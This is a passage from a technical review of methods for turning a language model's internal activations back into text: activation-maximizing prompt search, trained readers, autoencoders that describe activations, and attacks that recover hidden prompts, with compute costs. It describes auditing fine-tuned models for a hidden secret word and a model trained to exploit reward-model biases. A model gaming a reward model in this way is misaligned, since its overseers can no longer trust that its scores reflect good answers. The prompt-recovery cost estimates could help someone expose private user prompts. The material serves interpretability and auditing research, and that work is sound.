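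Projection is suited to finding the texts that move the state furthest along v, regardless of their other effects on it. Cosine similarity shows whether the state contains little besides v. Real states usually contain many features at once, so a high cosine similarity is probably unattainable for most single-feature directions.

To read concepts from a state, Gong, Huang and Wang (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026) first rank single tokens by projection, which favours tokens with long vectors. They then compare whole phrases by cosine similarity, because their procedure for estimating a phrase's vector doesn't give that vector a meaningful length.

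### What replaces exact match

Researchers measure how strongly a recovered text activates the direction instead of checking for an exact match. Cardoso and colleagues define the *activation ratio* as the text's activation divided by that of the strongest example in a large dataset. A ratio above 1 means the search found a text that activates the direction more strongly than any in the dataset. Their *activation rank* is the text's place among the 15 strongest dataset examples, from 1 (stronger than all of them) to 16 (weaker than all).

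If the method produces a description instead of an example, researchers can test the description. In *generation scoring*, a model writes short texts that fit the description, and the hit rate is the share of those texts that activate the feature at all. In *detection scoring*, a model uses the description to predict which existing texts activate the feature. The two scores can differ because a broad description may cover most of the texts that activate the feature but be too loose for a model to write new ones from it.

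### Trading activation against fluency

The text with the highest activation is usually gibberish, because the search has no reason to prefer readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, therefore maximize

L(x) = a(x) − λ × average of −log p(token given the earlier tokens)

where a(x) is the activation. The average is the text's cross-entropy, which is low when a language model finds the text predictable. A larger λ gives more fluent text and usually a lower activation.

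The best λ varies by direction, so evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) tries several at once. It keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, with values of λ from 0.1 to 10.

1. Make 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token, with GCG's gradient step to choose the new tokens.
2. Pool the variants, and for each λ keep the one with the highest L. The same variant can win for several values of λ.
3. Every 30 rounds, pick a λ at random, keep only the best prompt for it, and continue from there. This helps the search leave local optima.

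After 300 rounds, EPO has produced prompts ranging from fluent to garbled. One neuron in the model Pythia-12B responds to phrases that introduce examples. The EPO prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" produced an activation of 7.3. Its cross-entropy was 3.5, about average for a passage of this length. A garbled prompt ending in "example," reached an activation of 10.2, with a cross-entropy of 8.2. The EPO prompts also showed that the neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which a dataset scan would rarely find.

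Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on this neuron 60 times from different random prompts, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A low maximum in a single run is therefore weak evidence that no better text exists. Looking only at the strongest prompts can also be misleading, because nearly all prompts with activations above about 5 had to do with examples, while many unrelated prompts produced weaker activations.

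To find which tokens in a prompt matter, the researchers tried 32 replacements at each position and measured how far the activation could fall. A neuron in layer 2 depended only on tokens near the end of the prompt, while a neuron in layer 17 also depended on earlier ones.

They also tested 50 random directions at each of seven layers. EPO reached higher projections than the best of 1,024 random prompts or the best passage in 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but its reasonably fluent prompts did slightly worse than the ordinary passages. On the "example" neuron, EPO found prompts that activated it more strongly than the dataset did, even at ordinary levels of fluency.

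### How ADAPT searches

Cardoso and colleagues found that in 62% of cases, GCG reached higher activations when it started from natural text than when it started from random tokens. Their method, ADAPT, therefore builds its own starting texts. It then combines two kinds of token swap and keeps several groups of prompts separate.

1. **Beam search.** Three groups of texts grow separately from single tokens. The model proposes likely tokens to append or to insert in the middle, and each group keeps its best texts. ADAPT measures the feature at the last token, so appending alone can go wrong. For a feature that responds only to "foo", it would produce "foo foo foo", whereas an insertion can improve the context before the last "foo".
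2. **Mixed swaps.** In each of 25 rounds, ADAPT chooses at random between GCG swaps and swaps that take new tokens from the model's own predictions. The second kind helps with punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient tends to undervalue.
3. **Separate groups.** Each group always keeps its two best prompts. The remaining places go to the prompts that improve most on their own group's best, with a limit on each group's share. An early success in one group therefore can't crowd out the others.

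A fluency penalty increases during the run, so it has little influence on the early rounds.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 sparse-autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They chose features that varied in how often they activate, how many different tokens trigger them and how much of a passage they respond to. They compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST. BEAST is a beam search that appends likely tokens and uses no gradients. The table shows how often the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each column.

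| | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

At every layer, ADAPT's average activation ratio was about as high as the best baseline's or higher. Among the older methods, GCG did best on early layers and BEAST on the last ones. The two often failed on different features, which probably explains why combining beam search and gradients works well.

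The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPO. It ran for 50 rounds instead of the 300 that Thompson and colleagues used, and the score did not include fluency, which EPO partly optimizes for. Cardoso and colleagues also point out that GCG's result could be the best of six independent prompts, while EPO's prompts tend to become variants of one another.

Three people, one of them an author of the study, then rated prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious match with the dataset examples). ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. For GCG's prompts, activation and ratings had a correlation of 0.645, so the activation ratio seems to be a reasonable stand-in for human judgement.

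Adding a fluency penalty to GCG didn't make its prompts easier to interpret, and strong penalties lowered the activation. This is evidence against using such a penalty, at least for sparse-autoencoder features, which each tend to represent one thing. The result may not hold for neurons and arbitrary directions, which often respond to several unrelated things. For example, the prompts that most strongly activated one layer 3 neuron studied by Thompson and colleagues had no clear common theme.

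A search can also maximize two directions together. For a feature that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets, ADAPT produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. This fails for some pairs, for example when each feature needs a different last token.

### A suffix that imitates a steering vector

The most useful way to judge text recovered for a steering vector may be by the model's behaviour. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a version of GCG that searches for a suffix whose activations match those the steering vector would produce. For a vector that makes the model answer in German, the suffix reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

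This is compatible with the proof that steered states almost surely have no exact preimage, because the suffix only has to bring the activations close to those states.

### Why a bare direction is unfamiliar to a trained inverter

A difference between two states lacks the component that the states of real texts share, which is roughly their average μ. Suppose μ has length 8 and each text adds its own component of length 6 at right angles to μ. Every training state then has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to μ. A direction v at right angles to μ has a similarity of 0, and rescaling v to length 10 doesn't change that because it doesn't add the missing component.

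Adding a typical state μ to a direction v can make the input resemble the states an inverter was trained on. The vector μ + 6v has a similarity of 0.8 to μ, as the training states do. The result depends on the scale of v. At μ + v, the similarity is 0.99, so an inverter would probably describe an average text. At μ + 30v, it is 0.26, and the input no longer resembles the training states.

Training for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) also ignores a vector's length, because the reward depends only on the cosine similarity between the original vector and its reconstruction. In the two-dimensional example, (2, 0) would receive the maximum reward as a reconstruction of v and (6, 8) would receive a low one, even though (6, 8) has the larger projection onto v.

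### Training a reader on directions

Another remedy is to train on directions in the first place. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, let a model describe directions from its own activation space. They put the direction h in place of a word in a question about that word's meaning. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small adapter,

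f(h) = αh + c

where α is a single number and c is a vector. The training pairs consist of decoder vectors from sparse autoencoders and the labels that a language model had written for those features.

On new features from Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 4.83 with no adapter, 4.54 with rescaling by α alone, and 1.79 with c added. The best adapter, which had many more parameters, reached 1.62. Adding c therefore accounts for about 85% of the best adapter's improvement over no adapter.

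The vector c plays a similar role to the typical state μ, but it isn't an average activation. When the model receives a zero vector plus c, it writes a generic description in the style of the training labels, so part of the lower loss reflects style. The gap is smaller with generation scoring. Without the adapter, Pepper and colleagues tried six lengths for each direction, kept the best description and got a hit rate of 30%, compared with 46% with the adapter.

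Length matters because each direction works only within its own narrow range of lengths. Outside that range, the model still writes fluent descriptions, but they describe the wrong thing. For one feature, the model without an adapter described a small mound of earth, an alarm or a formal meeting, depending on the length. With the adapter, it wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and every text generated from that description activated the feature. The original label, which mentioned only completing a code snippet, had a hit rate of 2%. Pepper and colleagues chose this case because it was striking, but the adapter also did better than the labels on average. On Llama-3.3-70B, the best adapter had a hit rate of 69.7%, compared with 50.0% for the labels.

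An adapter trained on one kind of direction may still fail on another. For the second kind of direction in their study, Pepper and colleagues took the model's state after a request to explain a Wikipedia topic and subtracted the average over all topics. They counted a topic as identified if the description was closer to it than to any other topic. The feature scores in the table are for one collection of features from Llama-3.1-8B.

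| Adapter | Hit rate on features | Topics identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, six lengths tried | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| αh + c, trained on features | 59.2% | 8.4% |
| αh + c, trained on topics | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Full matrix plus c, trained on topics | 32.0% | 93.7% |

The full-matrix adapter identified topics best but did worse on features than no adapter. More than 90% of the variance in the topic vectors lies in about 200 of the 4,096 dimensions, while the features spread over nearly all of them. The adapter presumably learned to handle those 200 dimensions and distorted the rest.

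### Reading the difference between two models

Subtracting an original model's state from a fine-tuned model's state at the same token also gives a direction, which should reflect what the fine-tuning changed. In their October 2026 study, Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave NLAs these differences for 80 models fine-tuned with a secret word, 20 from each of four original models. The prompts were ordinary requests that didn't mention the word, and the NLA wrote four descriptions of each difference.

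For most of the models, at least one description at some position in the input named the secret word. The best positions came before the user's prompt, in the system prompt and the markers around it. The states there don't depend on what the user writes, so the difference contains only the effect of fine-tuning. An auditor could therefore read the secret before the model generates anything. Within the user's prompt, the rates for individual models were mostly below 30%.

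Because each early position gives only one vector per model, the NLA tends to name the word there almost every time or almost never. When one position fails, another usually works, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend checking several. The extra training on differences that helped Qwen2.5-7B so much used only two prompt positions, but the improvement spread to most later positions.

Broader changes were harder to identify. The researchers also tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. A language-model agent tried to infer the fine-tuning topic from the descriptions, and its answers were graded from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with the NLA and 3.18 with an activation oracle. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80.

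The Activation Difference Lens, which requires no training, had the best average score, 3.55. It interprets activation differences by converting them to scores over the model's vocabulary and by steering the model with them. The NLA's descriptions usually began with the genre of the text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, and the agent mistook the genre for the main finding. Part of the NLA's low score may therefore reflect how its descriptions are worded.

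The study didn't settle how much the missing common component matters. The NLAs did well on word analogies, whose vectors keep the component, but solving analogies also differs from finding a hidden word. An easy test would be to add the original model's average state to each difference and compare the descriptions.

### Sampling inputs that share a representation

Since many inputs can activate a direction, a sample of them may be more useful than the single strongest one. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, sample inputs whose activations lie close to a chosen activation h*. Their method builds on InversionView and gives each input x a weight proportional to

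k(d(f(x), h*) / ε)

where k decreases with distance and ε sets the size of the neighbourhood. The distance d is based on cosine similarity, and only activations within 10% of the target's length count as close. Sampled inputs therefore share the target's direction and approximate length.

A fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with extra layers that feed in the activation generates the samples. Training adds noise to the activations because the generator otherwise tends to memorize which text belongs to which activation. In a test on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, an average of 3.5% of the samples fell outside the neighbourhood, compared with 10.2% for InversionView.

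To test what an activation encodes, Luo and colleagues measure the *feature consistency rate*, the share of samples that keep some property of the original input. One test used sentences in which two people go to a store and one gives the other a drink. Earlier researchers had linked the five attention heads whose samples kept the recipient's name most consistently to choosing that name.

In prompts that teach Gemma 2 2B a translation task by example, the attention outputs began to encode the task around layer 13 and the word to translate around layer 16. This may explain why earlier researchers could extract the abstract task only from a few middle layers.

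The consistency rate needs a baseline, because samples unrelated to the activation would still score 50% for a property with two equally common values. Luo and colleagues also report that the method works reliably only on inputs of tens of tokens.

All their targets were activations of real inputs. One could adapt the method to a single direction by sampling texts whose projection v · f(x) exceeds a threshold and looking for what they have in common. The generator might perform poorly, because its training data would contain few texts with very high projections.

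### No direct comparison yet

No published study seems to have run both a search over texts and a trained inverter or reader on the same directions. Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT only with other searches, while Pepper and colleagues compared their adapters with other readers and with existing labels.

The two studies' published results can't be compared directly, although both used sparse-autoencoder features. Their main models were different, and ADAPT maximizes a feature's activation, which depends on the encoder vector, whereas the adapters take the decoder vector as input. The scores also differ, because a text counts towards the hit rate if it activates the feature at all, while an activation ratio of 1 requires a text that activates the feature as strongly as the best example in a large dataset.

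A fair test would be relatively easy to set up. Generation scoring already turns a description into texts, so researchers could compare the activation ratios of these texts and ADAPT's prompts. They could also give a judge either the description or the prompts and ask it to predict which other texts activate the feature. Search would probably do better on the first test because it optimizes activation directly. The trained reader may well do better on the second, since a clear description is easier to generalize from than ten tokens of nearly unintelligible text.

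## Compute per query and when training pays for itself

A search takes a lot of computing time for every target. A trained inverter takes most of its computing time once, during training, and much less for each target after that. The number of targets determines which method takes less computing time overall.

### The break-even point

Suppose one search costs c_s, training an inverter costs C, and one query to the trained inverter costs c_i. For N targets, the searches cost N × c_s in total and the inverter costs C + N × c_i. The totals are equal at

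N = C / (c_s − c_i)

and beyond that number the inverter is cheaper. If a query costs as much as a search, training never pays for itself. A convenient unit of cost is the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor running for an hour, as long as both methods run on the same kind of processor.

The formula assumes that both methods recover text equally well. If search recovers a share p_s of the texts and the inverter a share p_i, one can compare the cost per recovered text instead, which gives

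N = C / (c_s × p_i / p_s − c_i)

This version still treats all texts as interchangeable. It doesn't help someone who needs one particular text that the inverter can't recover.

### Published times

| Method and target | Hardware | Text length | Reported cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIPIT, GPT-2 Small | 1 RTX A6000 | 10 tokens | 0.65 s per token | Słowikowski and Majewski |
| Continuous variant, baseline setting | 1 RTX A6000 | 10 tokens | 15.4 to 17.8 s per token | Słowikowski and Majewski |
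| Continuous variant, high-accuracy setting | 1 RTX A6000 | 10 tokens | 27.5 to 30.6 s per token | Słowikowski and Majewski |
| SODA, TinyStories-33M, 1,000 steps | L4 or RTX A6000 | 7 tokens | 12 s per text | Skapars and colleagues |
| SODA, GPT-2 Small, 1,000 steps | L4 or RTX A6000 | 7 tokens | 30 s per text | Skapars and colleagues |
| SODA, Qwen-2.5-3B, 100,000 steps | L4 or RTX A6000 | 1 to 10 tokens | 24.7 minutes per text | Skapars and colleagues |
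| ADAPT, one feature of Gemma 2 2B | 1 A40 | about 10 tokens | 80 s per feature | Cardoso and colleagues |
| Vec2Text, training the slowest model | 4 RTX A6000s | 32 or 128 tokens | about 2 days (192 GPU-hours) | Morris and colleagues |
| Natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning only | 16 H100s | – | 1.5 days (576 GPU-hours) | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |

The continuous variant takes 27 to 47 times as long as SIPIT on the same prompts. SIPIT stops as soon as a real token matches, whereas the variant often runs to its step limit. The variant's times per token fall into two clusters, one for tokens where it finishes early and one for tokens where it reaches the limit.

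On a model as small as GPT-2, even SIPIT's gradients may be unnecessary. Testing all 50,257 tokens at one position takes about 8.5 trillion operations if the program stores its results for the prefix. An A6000 could in principle do that in well under a second if it tested the tokens in large batches. On an 8-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token vocabulary, the same check takes more than 200 times as many operations, so testing likely candidates first saves much more computation.

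The three SODA times are hard to compare. They work out to 12 milliseconds per step for TinyStories-33M, 30 for GPT-2 Small and 15 for Qwen-2.5-3B, although the Qwen model is about 35 times the size of GPT-2 Small. Skapars and colleagues write that time depends mainly on model size, so the Qwen searches probably ran in parallel on a shared processor. At 30 milliseconds per step, a GPT-2 Small search that used all 100,000 steps would take 50 minutes.

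Failed searches use the most compute because they never stop early. On TinyStories-33M, SODA found about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, or roughly 12 seconds. Raising that to 99.4% took a limit of 100,000 steps, or up to 20 minutes for each remaining input. For ten-token inputs to GPT-2 Small, SODA's success rate was 0.2%, so one success takes about 500 searches of up to 50 minutes each, or around 400 GPU-hours. Nobody seems to have built an inverter that can recover such inputs from the logits, but one would almost immediately save more compute than its training used.

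SODA's cost also rises if the length of the input is unknown, since the search has to try each length in turn.

### The break-even for ten-token prompts

Słowikowski and Majewski used the same GPU model as Morris and colleagues, the RTX A6000, so both papers' times can be counted in the same GPU-hours. Morris and colleagues' Vec2Text inverts embeddings, not GPT-2's hidden states, so its 192 GPU-hours are only a proxy for the GPU time needed to train an inverter on those states. The table also includes a hypothetical training run of 48 GPU-hours. The table assumes that a trained inverter uses no compute per query, and it is based on the 100 prompts on which Słowikowski and Majewski ran all three searches.

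| Search | Exact match | Time per prompt | Break-even at 48 GPU-hours | Break-even at 192 GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous variant, baseline | 73% | 178 s | 970 prompts | 3,900 prompts |
| Continuous variant, high-accuracy | 96% | 306 s | 560 prompts | 2,300 prompts |
| SIPIT | 100% | 6.5 s | 27,000 prompts | 106,000 prompts |

The baseline setting averaged 154 seconds per prompt on the larger batch of 450, which moves its break-even points to about 1,100 and 4,500 prompts.

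The SIPIT row gives the relevant break-even point for choosing between search and training, because SIPIT is both faster and more accurate than the continuous variant on these targets.

The break-even figure of 106,000 prompts is also a low estimate. If each inverter query took one second, the figure would rise to about 126,000, and at 6.5 seconds the inverter would never break even. The inverter in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* recovered only 61% of familiar short prompts exactly. At that rate, an inverter would need about 173,000 prompts to match SIPIT's compute per recovered text, even if its queries took no compute.

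With a beam of eight, Vec2Text's encoder queries would cost more than embedding its training data after about 4,200 recovered texts. Morris and colleagues report no time per text, but they put the price of embedding 5 million training documents of 70 tokens each at $35 in 2023. Kim and colleagues later counted about 82,600 tokens of encoder queries per recovered text at that beam size, which would cost 0.8 cents at the same price per token.

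### Longer prompts and larger models

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* gives no running times, but it gives enough detail for a rough estimate. Running text through a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and computing gradients for the input takes about two more. The lower half of Llama-3-8B has about 4 billion parameters. At the default 50,000 steps, a Token Basis Selection (TBS) search for a 384-token prompt therefore takes about

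50,000 × 384 × 16 billion ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations.

Dong and colleagues trained their long-prompt inverter for ten passes over 9,485 instructions, each cut to 256 tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and T5-base has about 220 million parameters, so this comes to roughly 3 × 10^16 operations. Computing the training states with Llama adds another 2 × 10^16. By this estimate, training the inverter takes about a sixth as much compute as a single search, so the inverter uses less compute overall even if it recovers only one prompt.

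The search might work with fewer steps. On Llama-2, TBS stopped improving after about 20,000 steps at layer 16 and about 30,000 at layer 24. Even at 20,000 steps, one search would take more than twice as much compute as training.

For short prompts, the inverter needed far more training data, about 2 million prompts, and each search takes less compute. The same calculation gives a break-even point of roughly 25 prompts. Most of the training compute goes to running Llama on those 2 million prompts.

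SIPIT would again be a stronger competitor. If it tested about 270 tokens per position, as it did on Llama-3.1-8B in tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, a 384-token prompt would take about 2.5 × 10^15 operations. The long-prompt inverter would then save as much compute as its training used after about 20 prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues used ten-token prompts, so the number of tokens tested per position may be different on long prompts.

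The break-even is 20 prompts here and 106,000 for GPT-2, partly because of how the search's compute scales. The search runs the target model many times for each token, so its compute grows with the size of that model and the length of the prompt, while the inverter can stay small. The amount of training also differed greatly. Vec2Text's Wikipedia models were trained on 5 million passages of 32 tokens for 100 epochs, about 16 billion tokens in all, while the inverter for long prompts was trained on about 24 million.

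These counts don't measure accuracy, and the low-compute inverter was clearly less accurate than TBS, especially on programming problems. Operation counts also differ from running times, because a small model that generates one token at a time leaves much of a large processor idle.

### Memory and length

A gradient-based search must hold the target model's layers and their intermediate results in memory. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* reports that attacking the 70-billion-parameter Llama took 7 times as long and 10 times as much memory as attacking a 7-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits per number, half of the larger model's weights alone take up about 70 gigabytes, more than the 48 gigabytes on an A6000 GPU. A one-shot inverter needs the target model only during training and can then run on an ordinary computer, which may matter more to an attacker than the total number of operations.

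The choice of distance measure can increase memory use. The best results on long prompts used cosine distance between states, and Dong and colleagues report that the memory needed for cosine distance grows with the square of the prompt's length.

Length also affects time differently for each method. SIPIT's number of tests grows in proportion to the length, and so does its work if the program stores its results for the prefix. If it recomputed the prefix for each test, a prompt ten times as long would take nearly 100 times as much work. TBS takes the same number of steps at any length, but each step covers all the tokens. SODA tends to need more steps for longer inputs, although its success rate falls more slowly than the number of possible inputs grows. An inverter's query time grows with the length of the text it writes.

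Natural language autoencoders write a description of every activation, and each description is about the same length whatever the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put this length at around 500 tokens, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens needs about 5 million tokens of description. They consider that about the practical limit. Even after training, reading every activation in a transcript still takes a lot of compute.

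### One training run for each layer and model

An inverter is normally trained on one layer of one model, and all N targets in the formula have to come from that layer. Covering the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B separately would multiply the training compute by 32. A search can switch to another layer without any preparation.

The best layer to train on may also be unclear in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a model that scores answers during training. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned these biases. Descriptions from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model named individual habits but never the idea behind them. Researchers who trained only the second autoencoder would have missed the main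 finding.

Transfer between related models saves some of this training compute. The T5 inverter for Llama-3.1 also worked on Llama-3, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. If one training run serves ten related models, the targets from all ten count towards N.

Simpler training can also lower C. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prepared models to answer questions about activations in two ways, with full autoencoder training and with PastLens, which teaches the model to reproduce up to 50 tokens before the activation. PastLens took less compute and often did about as well. But in one test, some PastLens models trained on 2 or 3 million sequences tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

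Researchers can share compute across many directions without training anything by running the target model once over a large collection of text and recording the strongest examples for thousands of features. Cardoso and colleagues note that this takes too much compute when someone wants to examine only a few directions or a new kind of component. Their own search takes 80 seconds per feature, so ten features take about 13 minutes, while an autoencoder with 16,000 features would take about 360 GPU-hours.

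### The amortization gap

A trained inverter uses the same parameters for every target, while a search can adapt its answer to each one. The quality lost this way is called the amortization gap. The term comes from Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), who studied variational autoencoders, models that compress data into a probability distribution over a few hidden variables. They compared the distribution a trained network produced for each data point with the best distribution of the same kind for that point alone.

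For inversion, let x̂(h) be the inverter's text for a target h. The gap can then be written as the average over targets of

d(f(x̂(h)), h) − min over x of d(f(x), h)

The first term is the inverter's re-encoding error, and the second is the smallest error any text could achieve. For a noise-free target that came from a real text, the second term is zero, so the whole re-encoding error is amortization gap. The second term is above zero for a noisy or steered state, and that part of the error is not due to the inverter.

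In Vec2Text's tests on 32-token Wikipedia passages, the embeddings of the one-shot inverter's guesses had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to their targets. Correction with beam search raised the average to 0.99. Morris and colleagues describe training the one-shot inverter as "amortizing the combinatorial optimization" into a network's weights.

Comparing an inverter with a practical search doesn't measure the amortization gap directly, because the search may also miss the minimum. SODA fails on nearly all ten-token inputs to GPT-2 Small, even though the correct text has zero error. An inverter that matched SODA on those inputs would still have a large amortization gap.

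More training narrows the gap, but with diminishing returns. In natural language autoencoders, the variance explained grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If training for ten times as many steps added 0.1 to the variance explained, adding another 0.1 would take ten times as many steps again.

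## Using a learned guess to start or narrow a search

A search can correct errors in a trained inverter's guess, and starting with that guess may save the search some work. The two can be combined in two ways. A *warm start* begins the search from the inverter's text instead of random or blank text, and from there only the objective guides the search. A *learned proposal* ranks the candidates so that the search tests the most likely ones first.

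If a search works down a ranked list until a token matches, a bad guess only delays it, because it will still reach the right token. But when a search starts from a guessed text, a bad guess may leave it stuck in a local minimum that it would have avoided from a random start.

### Refining a network's guess in variational autoencoders

Warm starts were in use for variational autoencoders well before anyone tried them on prompts. For each data point x, such a model needs a set of numbers λ that describes a distribution over its hidden variables. A trained network can produce λ in one pass, or gradient steps can find it separately for each x. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, do one after the other:

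λ₀ = network(x)

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + α × gradient of ELBO(λₖ)

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to x, and α is the step size. Training backpropagates through all the steps, so the network learns to produce a λ₀ from which the steps reach a high ELBO.

The table compares this method with its parts. Lower is better in every column. The text column gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each word. The other two columns give the negative ELBO.

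| Method | Artificial sequences | Text (Yahoo questions) | Images (handwritten characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | 21.77 | 62.5 | 90.43 |
| 20 gradient steps from a random start | 22.33 | 62.9 | 90.51 |
| Network, then 20 steps, without training through the steps | not tested | 62.7 | 90.19 |
| Network, then 20 steps, with training through the steps | 20.13 | 60.4 | 90.05 |

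The artificial sequences are the closest parallel to inversion because the researchers fixed the model that generates the data, as the target model is fixed in inversion. The best possible score was about 19.63. The network alone missed it by 2.14, the random start by 2.70 and the combination by 0.50.

In the other two columns, the generative model was also being trained, and most of the gain on text seems to have come from that. When Kim and colleagues ran 40 gradient steps from a random start on a standard autoencoder that was already trained, perplexity fell only from 62.7 to 62.3.

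The third row is relevant to text inverters, which are also trained to make the best first guess they can without regard to any later search. Starting a search from such a guess helped on images, but on text it did no better than the network alone. Training an inverter through the search would be difficult because token swaps have no gradient. SODA's continuous scores do have gradients, but passing them back through thousands of steps would take a lot of memory.

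### Starting a prompt search from an inverter's samples

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024) directly tested warm starts on text in *Was it Slander?*, a year before they introduced SODA. They imagine a user who publishes an offensive output and accuses a language model of writing it. The developer has the output but not the prompt, and wants to find the prompt or show that none exists. The target is only text, which carries much less information than logits or a hidden state.

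Their search is a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It keeps 1,000 prompts and favours those that make the target output most probable. It produces the next generation by mixing pairs of prompts and randomly replacing, inserting, deleting or swapping tokens.

The researchers used 30 prompts of fewer than 15 tokens and a time limit of 200 minutes. For the warm starts, they used Morris and colleagues' baseline T5 inverter, which reads only the output text. In the table, the search "reproduces the output" if its best prompt makes the output at least as probable as the true prompt does. Each cell gives the value before and after the search.

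| Starting texts | Output reproduced | BLEU | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | 13% → 31% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| The inverter's single most likely guess | 53% → 69% | 15 → 14 | 38 → 35 |
| Many samples from the inverter | 72% → 83% | 19 → 15 | 41 → 40 |
| Copies of the output itself | 86% → 99% | 12 → 10 | 40 → 37 |

Exact match was zero in every row, before and after.

Starting from a learned guess, the search reached 83% on its own measure, compared with 31% from random tokens. Most of that lead existed before the search began, which added 11 points, or about three prompts out of 30. But the texts became less similar to the true prompts during the search, with BLEU falling from 19 to 15.

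The inverter also had an advantage in this test because all 30 prompts came from a collection it had trained on. A longer test on 50 prompts of up to 64 tokens, with GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B-Chat as targets, ran for 40 hours and still recovered none of the prompts exactly.

Particle swarm optimization, a second search method, lost the benefit of a good starting guess in a different way. It moves vectors around in the embedding space of a small autoencoder, which turns each vector back into text. The search started from the same kind of inverter samples, but passing them through the autoencoder destroyed their wording, so their BLEU was zero before the first step. The share of outputs reproduced stayed at 73% throughout the search.

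### Why the search moved away from the true prompts

Many prompts can lead to the same output, and the true prompt is rarely the one that makes that output most probable. In GPT-2, the output "Your face is ugly" had a probability that rounded to zero after a request for an insult, about 0.000006 after the prompt "Your face is pretty.", and 0.39 after a string of English fragments and odd symbols.

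Bayes' rule shows what the search leaves out. For an output y, the most probable prompt is the one that maximizes

log P(y given x) + log p(x)

where p(x) is how likely someone is to type x. The genetic algorithm maximizes only the first term. Suppose a string of gibberish makes the output 100 times as probable as the true prompt does, but people are a billion times less likely to type it. The search prefers the gibberish, although the true prompt is ten million times as probable overall. The inverter's samples reflect both terms, so a search on the first term alone gradually removes what the inverter contributed from the second.

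Even a search that started at the true prompt would have left it as soon as a random change made the output more probable. The success of starting from a copy of the output fits this explanation. Skapars and colleagues found that the resulting prompts mostly kept the copied text and added uninterpretable tokens around it. They suspect these tokens work as an instruction to repeat the text.

A quick check before using a warm start is to begin the search at some known true texts and see whether it stays there. In theory, a search on a full set of logits or a hidden state should stay there, because the true text has zero error and almost surely no other text does. So the negative result on output text is weak evidence about warm starts on activations.

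Adding an estimate of log p(x) to the objective should help when recovering a prompt from output text. The fluency penalty later tried with SODA does roughly this, and slightly improved recovery of natural text. But the added term can't recover a prompt that the output doesn't identify. If the output is only "Yes", many ordinary questions fit equally well.

### Letting a language model rank the tokens

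Full-state targets don't have this problem, because a search can test each token against its own state. The only remaining choice is the order in which to test the vocabulary, and a learned guess is very effective for setting that order.

Thomas and colleagues order the tokens with an ordinary language model, which they call the proposal model. At each position, it ranks the whole vocabulary by how likely each token is to follow the text recovered so far. The search then tests the tokens in that order until one matches. The proposal model never receives the target activation. In their experiments it was the model under attack, so the method needed no extra training.

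This reduced the average number of tests per position from half the vocabulary to about 100. Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so a 50-token prompt takes about 5,000 tests instead of 6.4 million. The researchers also stored the target model's intermediate results for the prefix and reused them for every candidate. On ten prompts, this reuse alone made the attack about 20 times as fast. Together, the two changes cut the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to around two minutes.

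Even with a good language model, a few surprising tokens can raise the average to 100. If the right token ranks about second at 95% of positions and about 2,000th at the other 5%, the average is about 102. The search would still find a random password, but the ranking would be of little use, and the number of tests per token could approach half the vocabulary or more.

Noise also reduces the saving. If no token comes within the threshold, the method tests the entire vocabulary and returns the closest token. A looser threshold avoids this but produces more false matches.

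SIPIT, which orders tokens by gradient, tested about 270 tokens per position on Llama-3.1-8B. Nikolaou and colleagues report that it took an average of 549 seconds to recover a ten-token prompt on that model, while the other attack took two minutes for 50 tokens. The number of tests is a better measure of the two orderings than time, because the attacks ran different code and SIPIT computes a gradient before every test.

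The two orderings should fail on different tokens, because a language model's ranking works best on predictable text, while SIPIT was at least as quick on random sequences. A search could alternate between the two lists, testing the next untested token from each in turn. It would then find the right token after at most twice as many tests as the better list needs alone.

### Two sets of candidates in the prompt inversion attack

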